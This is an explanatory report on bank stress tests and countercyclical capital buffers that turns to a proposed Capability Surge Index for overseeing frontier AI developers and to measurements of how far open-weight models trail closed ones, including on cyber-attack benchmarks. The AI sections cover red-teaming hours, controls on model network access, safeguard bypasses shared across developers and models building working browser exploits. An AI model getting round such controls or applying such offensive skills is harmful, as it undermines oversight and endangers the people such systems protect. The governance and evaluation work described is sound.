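American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains that the full requirement adds this buffer to a 4.5% minimum, plus a surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The invented bank doesn't face the surcharge, so it needs 7.5%, or $15 billion. If it enters the imagined recession with 7.5%, pays its planned dividends (0.6 points) and suffers the projected losses (2.4 points), it ends up at exactly 4.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer still meets the minimum, but it faces limits on dividends, share repurchases and some bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

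The buffer also grows with the bank's exposure to things it cannot control. Each $10 billion of commercial property lending adds $0.8 billion to the projected loss, which raises the buffer by about 0.4 percentage points before counting the income from the loans. The bank can then decide whether the lending is worth the extra capital.

However, the capital requirement changes when the scenario does, which is the banks' main practical objection. Suppose the next year's scenario has a milder fall in property prices, so the projected loss on those loans is 5% instead of 8%. The projected fall in the ratio shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.8, the formula gives 2.4%, and the floor raises the buffer to 2.5%. The requirement has dropped by $1 billion even though the bank has the same loans, and it could rise again a year later.

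### The June 2026 results and the frozen buffers

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion in the severely adverse scenario. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7%. Every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum. The 1.6-point fall was the smallest since the 2020 reform (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

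Projected loan losses were larger than a year earlier because loan balances had grown by about 10% during 2025, mostly on credit cards and in lending to businesses, and the scenario for corporate bonds and commercial property was harsher. Higher interest income more than offset the larger losses. The Federal Reserve's models project income partly from recent results, and banks had just had a good year. The small fall may not mean that banks became safer, because it depends on those earnings continuing in a recession. The test also covered 32 banks, up from 22 in 2025.

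A fall of 1.6 points would leave a typical bank with the minimum buffer of 2.5%, unless it planned dividends worth more than 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets. The test therefore matters most for banks that do clearly worse than average.

In 2026, though, it had no effect on any bank's requirement. The Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027. It had announced those buffers in August 2025, and they took effect that October (Federal Reserve, 2025). The models were out for public comment, and Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would give the Federal Reserve "the opportunity to correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". It is reasonable not to set requirements with models that may soon change, but for a year a bank that had taken on riskier loans kept its old buffer.

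### The new rules and the objection to them

The public comment concerned two sets of proposals. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to average each bank's results over two years, so that the buffer would vary less from year to year, and to give banks more time to adjust to a new requirement. For the invented bank, the two-year average fall in its ratio would be 2.1 points, and its second-year buffer would be 2.7% instead of 2.5%. In October the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full, to invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and to add guides for many more variables.

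The new guides cover share prices, market volatility, commercial property, several interest rates and the international variables. Most give a range, such as a fall of 30% to 45% in commercial property prices. The Federal Reserve had already applied the proposed guides in the 2026 test. Where it had a choice, it set most variables about two-thirds of the way towards the severe end of the range. A bank could then predict much of the scenario from published data.

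The Federal Reserve adopted final versions of both on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, gives more detail. Averaging begins in 2028 so that it includes only results from models the public has had a chance to criticise. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in requirements without changing the total much. Michael Barr, a governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, voted against, arguing that the changes would significantly weaken the test and leave the largest banks relying on an exercise that was no longer credible.

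The disagreement is partly about how banks respond to a predictable test. A bank that knows the models and most of the scenario can plan its capital better and check the Federal Reserve's work. One commenter on the 2026 proposal tried and failed to reproduce several of the published paths from the documentation. But the bank can also shift into assets whose risk the models underestimate. The Federal Reserve concedes that firms may reduce their requirements this way "without a commensurate reduction in risk". It expects severe scenarios to limit the problem. A more severe scenario helps less if the model underestimates losses on a particular asset, because the same faulty model still calculates those losses.

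### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States used a stress test to set capital requirements before the Federal Reserve introduced its own. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set their capital with a stress test of house prices and interest rates. Both companies met the requirement, and OFHEO's director still described them as adequately capitalised in July 2008. The government took control of both that September, and the Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion to keep them solvent.

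Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the reasons in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a 2015 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They focused on the part of OFHEO's model that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults.

- **The model stood still.** OFHEO kept the same equations and the same estimated parameters for as long as the rule was in force, while the mortgage market changed around them. The estimates described the behaviour of older loans.
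- **The scenario was too mild.** The imagined fall in house prices was much less serious than the one that came.

Each fault on its own led the test to underestimate mortgage losses and the capital the companies needed. Neither a harsher scenario nor a better model would have been enough alone, which matters for anyone copying the method. OFHEO had also written its model into a detailed public regulation, which made it slow to revise. The Federal Reserve's critics can cite this as a reason to worry about inviting comment on every material change to the models.

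The Federal Reserve cites the study as a reason to keep its scenarios severe. It says it will keep revising its models and will reconsider the guides if a future crash breaks the historical pattern. The new procedure allows for revision every year, which OFHEO did not manage. Whether revisions keep up with a fast-changing market depends on how often the Federal Reserve is willing to change a model that banks have planned around.

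### Silicon Valley Bank and the direction of interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory stress test when it collapsed in March 2023. Its parent company had about $210 billion in assets, which put it in the group tested every other year, but it had grown past $100 billion so recently that its first test was not due until 2024. The collapse raises the question of whether the test would have given any warning, but it does not show that a bank can pass the test and then fail.

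Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies, which deposited large sums in 2020 and 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. When the Federal Reserve raised short-term interest rates by 4.5 percentage points in under a year, the market value of those bonds fell, because investors could buy new ones that paid more. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a shortfall almost as large as its $16 billion of equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

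Recessions usually bring lower interest rates, so the Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario of February 2022 kept short-term rates near zero, and the February 2023 scenario had them fall to near zero. Lower rates raise the value of existing bonds, so in such a scenario a bank with a large stock of long-term bonds looks safer than its competitors.

A scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the problem either. Under the rules for banks of this size, unrealised losses on the bank's bonds did not reduce its regulatory capital. Its CET1 ratio would therefore have moved little unless the test also assumed a run on deposits that forced the bank to sell the bonds, and capital tests do not usually include one.

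Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which appeared in April 2023. It blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had been slow to see the weaknesses and to insist that the bank fix them. It also found that the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. These breaches were a valid warning, but in April 2022 the bank lowered the measured risk by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, without changing its bond holdings.

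Supervisors had begun to consider the direction of interest rates before the failure. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve announced an additional exploratory shock with higher inflation and rising rates, but applied it only to the trading books of the largest banks and did not use it to set capital requirements. In 2024 it added exploratory scenarios in which deposits suddenly became more expensive, including one with rising rates, but these did not affect requirements either. Under the final rules of September 2026, banks with large trading operations will face two global market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count towards its result.

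The main scenario is still a single recession with falling interest rates. The Federal Reserve accepts that no single scenario can cover everything, but argues that a severe enough one leaves banks able to survive other events that cause similar losses. That argument works well for credit losses, since capital that would cover bad mortgages would also cover bad business loans. It is weaker for interest rates, where the same change can help one bank and ruin another. In the 2026 test, falling rates added to the capital of some large banks by raising the value of their bonds, though by less than in 2025.

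### Reverse stress tests

A bank can look for such gaps with a *reverse stress test*, which starts from the bank's own failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. British regulators made these tests compulsory for many firms after the 2008 crisis, and US regulators recommended them to large banks in 2012.

The bank's staff first define failure, which usually happens well before the bank runs out of capital. A bank may fail as soon as its large depositors lose confidence in it. The staff then look for events, alone or in combination, that would cause the bank to fail, judge whether each is plausible, and decide what to do about the plausible ones.

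Suppose a bank has $10 billion of equity and $50 billion of long-term bonds whose *duration* is six years. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, and for small changes:

loss ≈ value of the bonds × duration × rise in yields

A rise of one percentage point in bond yields costs the bank about $3 billion, so a rise of about 3.3 points would wipe out its equity. If the managers believe that large depositors would run once losses reached half the equity, they should expect the bank to fail after a rise of about 1.7 points. Yields on 10-year US government bonds rose by more than 2 points during 2022 alone. The managers could have prepared for that rise without predicting it, by noticing that such a rise had happened before and then selling some of the bonds, hedging them, or finding depositors who were less likely to leave together.

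Reverse stress testing needs no long record of past losses, so an AI developer could also use it, for example by working back from a catastrophe involving its own model to the safeguards and outside conditions that would have allowed it. For banks and AI developers alike, many combinations of events can lead to the same failure, and the method does not give their probabilities. The people judging whether a combination is plausible are also often the ones who would have to give up profitable business if it were. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, who had changed an assumption about deposits to get back within a limit, could have dismissed an unwelcome reverse stress test just as easily. Supervisors do not use these exercises to set capital requirements, and banks seldom publish them, so there is little evidence on how often the results have changed a decision.

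## The credit gap and the countercyclical capital buffer

The stress capital buffer depends on each bank's own test results. Supervisors in many countries also set a *countercyclical capital buffer*, an extra requirement for every bank lending in the country. They raise it while debt across the economy is growing dangerously fast and cut it when the losses arrive. The Basel Committee added this buffer to the international rules in 2010 and gave supervisors an external indicator, the *credit-to-GDP gap*, as a starting point for setting it.

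The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes the buffer's main aim as leaving banks with enough capital to keep lending after a credit boom ends. The buffer may also slow the boom by making loans a little more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit. Like the card lender that cannot change the unemployment rate, the supervisor mainly prepares for the downturn.

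### How supervisors calculate the gap

A country's credit-to-GDP ratio is the debt of its households and non-financial companies as a percentage of a year's GDP. The Committee counts bonds and loans from foreign and non-bank lenders as well as loans from domestic banks, because banks suffer in a debt crisis even when other lenders caused it. It leaves out government debt, which tends to fall in booms and rise in recessions and would partly hide the swings in private debt.

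The ratio tends to rise over the decades as a financial system develops, so a high ratio is not a warning in itself. The gap measures how far the ratio has moved above its own slow-moving trend:

gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

The trend comes from a standard statistical tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which finds the line that makes this total as small as possible:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (changes in the trend's slope)²

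The first part keeps the line close to the data and the second keeps it smooth. The number λ sets the weight on smoothness. Economists usually choose 1,600 when they study business cycles with quarterly data. The Committee chose 400,000, which suits a credit cycle about four times as long, since 1,600 × 4⁴ is roughly 400,000.

The calculation is also *one-sided*, meaning the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. A supervisor in 2006 did not know what would happen to debt in 2008, so a fair test of the indicator for 2006 must leave out later data.

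### From the gap to the buffer

The Committee's guide converts the gap into a percentage of risk-weighted assets. At a gap of 2 points or less, the buffer is zero. At 10 points or more, it is 2.5%. Between the two it follows a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds of 2 and 10 points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the same formula as 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.

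The Committee chose the thresholds by looking at 24 past banking crises. The lower threshold had to be low enough that the gap would cross it two or three years before a crisis, so that banks had time to raise capital, but high enough that the gap would stay below it in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough that the buffer would reach its maximum before the worst crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s.

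The last column applies the formula to the Committee's figures for the United Kingdom to show what the guide would have produced before the 2007 crisis.

| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Q3 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Q3 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Q3 2007 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
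| Q1 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the crisis, as the Committee wanted, but the timing was still tight because banks get up to a year's notice of an increase and credit statistics appear some months after the quarter they describe. If officials had followed the guide exactly, banks would have had roughly half of the full buffer by the summer of 2007 and the rest by about the end of the year.

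### Guided discretion

Officials do not have to follow the guide. Under the Committee's rules, they calculate and publish the gap, consider it alongside other evidence, decide on the buffer themselves and explain the decision. This is *guided discretion*, in which an indicator provides a default and officials must give reasons for departing from it. The guidance says that the gap need not play a dominant role, but that officials should not ignore it altogether.

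The Committee had practical reasons for leaving room for judgement. When GDP falls, the credit-to-GDP ratio rises even if nobody borrows more, so a mechanical rule would require more capital in a recession. To avoid this, the Bundesbank keeps the previous quarter's guide whenever real GDP is lower than a year earlier. Other countries use more indicators. By 2014 the Bank of England was using 18, including the credit gap.

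Discretion also makes it easy for regulators to do nothing. Raising the buffer imposes a visible cost on banks during a boom, when few people are worried, and the benefit comes years later, if at all. When the pandemic began, the United States had never raised its buffer above zero.

If a country raised the buffer only for its own banks, foreign banks could take their business. To prevent this, the Committee uses *reciprocity*. The country where the borrowers live sets the rate, and foreign banks' home supervisors apply it to those banks' loans there, up to 2.5%. Each bank's buffer is an average of these rates, weighted by where it lends. A bank with 70% of its lending in a country with a 2% buffer and 30% in a country with a 1% buffer must hold a 1.7% buffer.

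### Release in a downturn

Officials announce increases in the buffer in advance, but cuts take effect immediately. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, advises officials to say how long they expect a cut to last. Otherwise banks may hold on to the released capital for fear that they will soon need it again.

The gap is a poor guide to when to cut the buffer. In the UK, it was still rising in early 2009, when GDP was shrinking and banks badly needed relief. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that the gap worked best for deciding when to build up the buffer, but that other measures were better for deciding when to release it. These include credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. Spreads rise as soon as investors become frightened, but they can also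 rise for unrelated reasons, so the Committee advises against relying on them alone.

Supervisors first released the buffer on a large scale in March 2020. The Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero on 11 March, cancelled a planned rise to 2%, and said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year. It estimated the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%.

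A credit boom had not caused this downturn. The UK gap was well below zero at the time, so following the guide would have meant having no buffer. The UK had capital to release only because its officials had departed from the guide. In the United States the buffer was already zero, so the Federal Reserve had nothing to cut.

### Keeping a buffer in normal times

The experience of 2020 encouraged more countries to adopt a *positive neutral* buffer, a rate above zero when risks are neither low nor high. The UK had done so in 2016 with a neutral rate of 1%, which it raised to 2% in December 2019. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that an increasing number of jurisdictions had adopted a positive neutral rate. It supports the practice but does not require it.

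Its current guidance gives two reasons. First, a buffer already in place can help with shocks unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. Second, banks hesitate to let their capital fall below a required buffer in bad times, partly because doing so restricts their dividends, and they may be more willing to use the capital after a supervisor formally removes the requirement.

MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024) reports that authorities with such buffers found them helpful in several crises, including the Covid shutdown. Those authorities were judging their own policy, and the buffer's effect in 2020 is hard to separate because governments were also guaranteeing loans and paying wages. Not every country is persuaded. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB and ESRB joint report on experiences of using the CCyB early* (2025) describes a European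 study that collected the costs and benefits authorities saw, as well as the views of countries without a neutral buffer.

A neutral buffer makes the indicator less important. Officials no longer need to spot a boom two or three years ahead to have something to release, because the first part of the buffer is always there. The drawback is that banks hold more capital in years when nothing goes wrong.

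### How well the gap predicts crises

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a 2014 BIS article by Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, compares six possible warning indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. A useful indicator has to be high before crises without being high too often at other times. The article scores each indicator on this trade-off, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 means the indicator perfectly separates the periods before crises from other times.

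The credit gap was the best single indicator between five and two years before a crisis. In the final two years before a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments did better. The other four indicators, which included the growth of credit, property prices and GDP, were generally worse and often gave unstable signals. Combinations of indicators can beat the gap, but they need data that are not available everywhere, and their results are harder to explain to banks and the public.

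The gap was less reliable in emerging economies, where it still did better than chance, but only slightly at horizons of more than three years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis attribute this to the small number of crises in that group, at most ten. The gap can also stop signalling danger too early, because a long boom eventually raises the trend and the gap shrinks even though the debt remains. In the Netherlands it signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, and the crisis came in 2008.

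The Basel Committee's own figures contain misses and false alarms. Germany's gap averaged −11 points in the year before its banks ran into trouble in 2007, and Switzerland's averaged about 1 point. Banks in both countries lost money on foreign assets, which a measure of domestic debt does not cover. Australia's gap averaged 17 points in 2007, but no systemic banking crisis followed.

### The objection from revised data

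Two Federal Reserve economists, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), doubted that officials could use the gap when they needed it. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, they calculated the US gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010 in two ways. The first used only the data up to that quarter. The second used all the data up to 2010, which gives a better estimate of the trend.

With the Committee's filter, the two versions had opposite signs 27% of the time. Edge and Meisenzahl picked out the quarters in which the gap looked unusually high at the time, meaning in the top tenth of its history so far. Only 40% of those quarters still looked unusually high with the full data, while 91% of the quarters that looked high in hindsight had also looked high at the time. Officials who followed the gap would therefore have raised the buffer unnecessarily more often than they failed to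 raise it when needed.

Estimates of the credit gap were revised mainly because of the filter, rather than corrections to the statistics. At the end of a series, the filter cannot distinguish a temporary surge in debt from the start of a steeper trend until later data are available.

Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated how much a false alarm would reduce lending. If supervisors had imposed a 2-point buffer at the end of 2001, US banks would have cut lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. The higher figure assumes that banks would also have built up an extra cushion of their own. Lending would then have shrunk over the following year about as much as it did after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

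Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap should be judged by whether the version available at the time predicts crises, since a supervisor never has the later data used to revise it. They tested a gap calculated with hindsight and found that it predicted crises better than the real-time gap only when a crisis was less than a year away, which is too late to build a buffer. They also cite estimates that one extra point of capital lowers GDP by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

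This reply is convincing for the buffer's main purpose, and one of the false alarms supports it. Edge and Meisenzahl count the second quarter of 2003 as a false alarm because the revised gap was not especially high. But the financial crisis began about four years later, so the warning came within the period in which Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would expect one, and a buffer that began to bind in 2004 might have been useful in 2007. False alarms can still do the harm that Edge and Meisenzahl describe, since a buffer imposed at the end of 2001 would have squeezed borrowers in a weak economy.

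The filter may also be more elaborate than necessary. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) showed that the gap is nearly the same as the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters. Officials could use that change instead and avoid arguments about the trend, but they would get most of the same false alarms. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports on another BIS study, in which Drehmann and James Yetman accepted that the filter has drawbacks but found problems with the proposed replacements too.

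The gap could also become less accurate because supervisors use it. If banks hold more capital whenever it rises, fewer high readings will end in a crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would count that as a success, but it would make the gap's accuracy harder to check.

### A Capability Surge Index for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. It argues that existing safety frameworks deal with one company's models at a time, and that nobody is responsible for noticing when risk builds up at several companies at once. The proposal covers the systems that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and are subject to few laws.

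A government coordinator would publish a *Capability Surge Index* and use it as bank supervisors use the credit gap. If the index rose, the coordinator would have to make a public decision and explain it, but would not have to tighten the rules. Mehta accepts that the index could not distinguish real acceleration from companies racing each other or copying ideas, and notes that the credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy financial development either.

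The main input is the recent rate of change in a total across the leading developers. For each model, the coordinator would calculate its *effective compute-at-risk*:

compute used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if as many people and other systems depend on it as on the most widely used model. Two faster signals supplement the total. One is models crossing danger thresholds that developers declared in advance, and the other is the rate of improvement on standard tests of long, multi-step tasks.

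The controls on each model would depend on its compute-at-risk and on two measures of how well its developer has tested it. The first is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model. An hour counts for less if the expert works for the developer or has limited access to the model. The second is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. Its autonomy is estimated at about 0.70 and its reach at about 0.15, but its developer has disclosed too little to be sure. The coordinator therefore uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. The central estimates would have given about 3.2 × 10²⁵, so the model is in that tier because its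 developer disclosed too little.

Experts have spent 1,680 hours attacking the model, but 588 count after the discounts, and the requirement is 1,000. The model's safety score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer must restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the system that builds the company's software, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

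A surge in the index would tighten such requirements for all the leading developers, though Mehta does not say by how much. If the coordinator raised the testing requirement from 1,000 to 1,500 hours, for instance, a developer that had done 1,200 would have to do more testing even though its model had not changed. The index would look back over a few weeks to a few quarters, because AI changes faster than credit. A model that crossed a danger threshold would face tighter controls immediately, without the year's notice that banks receive.

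The coordinator would also look for signals that no single company can see, such as the same method of bypassing safeguards working on models from two or more developers, or several developers crossing a danger threshold in the same period. Such problems could spread through what the companies share, including cloud providers, training data, software tools and staff who move between them.

The proposal is untested. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and Mehta says that its thresholds are illustrative. The US agencies that it suggests as coordinators have no power to demand the reports, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot. Most of the quantities don't exist yet in a form that anyone could add up:

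| Quantity | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know their own figures but do not report them all to one body |
| Autonomy and reach | No agreed method of scoring either |
| Weighted hours of expert testing | No common reporting, and the weights are placeholders |
| Safety consistency score | No agreed set of tests |
| Improvement on long tasks | Public test results exist, but no official set of tests for this purpose |
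| Signals shared across developers | Mehta says that the measurements "do not yet exist" |
| The index itself | No formula for combining the inputs, and no equivalent of the 2-point and 10-point thresholds |

The index scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, which could also hide the surges it is meant to detect. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy scores would stay the same and the total would rise only with training compute. The coordinator could avoid this by measuring autonomy on a fixed scale, or by rescoring older models whenever a more autonomous system appeared.

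The two systems also loosen at different times. Bank supervisors release the buffer when losses arrive, because the capital is there to absorb them, whereas Mehta would relax the AI controls when progress slows. Mehta argues that rules which sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. But slower progress doesn't make existing dangerous models any safer, so the coordinator would have to make sure it relaxed only the extra controls it had added for the surge.

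Mehta plans to test the system with simulated incidents, such as an attempted theft by an employee or a surge at several companies, and to measure how quickly people respond. These exercises could show whether the reporting works. To find out whether a rise in the index comes before real harm, researchers would need a record of past surges and their consequences, like the record of 24 crises behind the credit gap.

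## Measuring how far open-weight models lag the frontier

Mehta's index needs figures that nobody yet collects, but researchers already measure one outside condition that matters to AI developers. This is the *open-weight lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. During the lag, anyone who wants the capability has to go through a company that can refuse them, monitor their use and close their account. Once an open-weight model has the capability, they can run a copy that no company controls.

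The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), written with advisers from 30 countries, put the lag at less than a year and described it as shrinking over time. A developer deciding when to warn hospitals or software makers needs a more precise figure, but estimates depend heavily on what researchers measure and how.

### Measuring general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. It repeated the measurement for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

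For the newer figure, Epoch worked through the period day by day:

1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest score available on that day.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than this one.
3. It counted the days since that date, then averaged the counts for all the days in the period.

The measured lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better." A model's score is an estimate, so Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

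Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows why. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released five months earlier. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up, so it lagged by at least five months that day. But the plausible range for its score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, and Epoch's main rule would probably treat the two models as level.

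Epoch gives two reasons its own figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months.

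The newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release and then drops, so a developer that checks it only on release days will see its lowest values.

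Raschka's list also includes Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, which was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a higher score a month earlier. If the concern is who can obtain a capability, the relevant lag is the time until the first open-weight model has it, so Ergo's 175 days are irrelevant for this purpose.

Open-weight models can also score well below the best closed ones even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

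### Measuring cyber capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its mid-2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from exercises a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

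The second was a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a model had to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best.

Together, these results give AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none of them has defenders working against the attacker. It also warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from a test of cyber skills.

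AISI added that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models had made in April 2026. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had reached malicious users about five months after its announcement.

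A wider set of tests gives a longer lag for the same model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. He used Epoch AI's cyber index, which Epoch says combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test building attacks. GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview on one browser engine and still be behind it overall.

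| Measurement | Domain | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | Best available each day | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months on average, 6 under the strict rule |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| AISI, 2025 releases | Cyber | Several | 6 to 10 months |
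| AISI, 2026 releases | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei estimates that Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. His estimate is longer than most of these figures, perhaps because he can see models his company has not released.

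### Why one number misleads

How far open-weight models lag the frontier depends on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) summarises a 2024 Epoch report that found lags of 5 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 they trailed by about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

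The lag may also be different for biology. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, runs a monitoring platform that scores models from 15 developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar across the market, although the best models were mostly closed. Open-weight models scored notably lower only on biological risks. The platform does not measure the lag in months, but it is closer than most work in this field to the regular reports that banks use for external indicators.

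Benchmark scores can also differ from what people can do with a model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that customers pay closed developers for. Yet Raschka's method puts R1 130 days behind the frontier and Kimi K3 95 days behind, a much smaller change than that description suggests.

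A test by the security company Hacktron, described in *php2shell*, points the same way. Hacktron gave five models a working attack on a recently discovered flaw and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated system. Two closed models succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. The open-weight GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours, and the other two open-weight models did not complete the first step. One set of runs on one flaw cannot establish a lag, but it is a reason to doubt that open-weight models that match closed ones on a benchmark would also match them against a real target.

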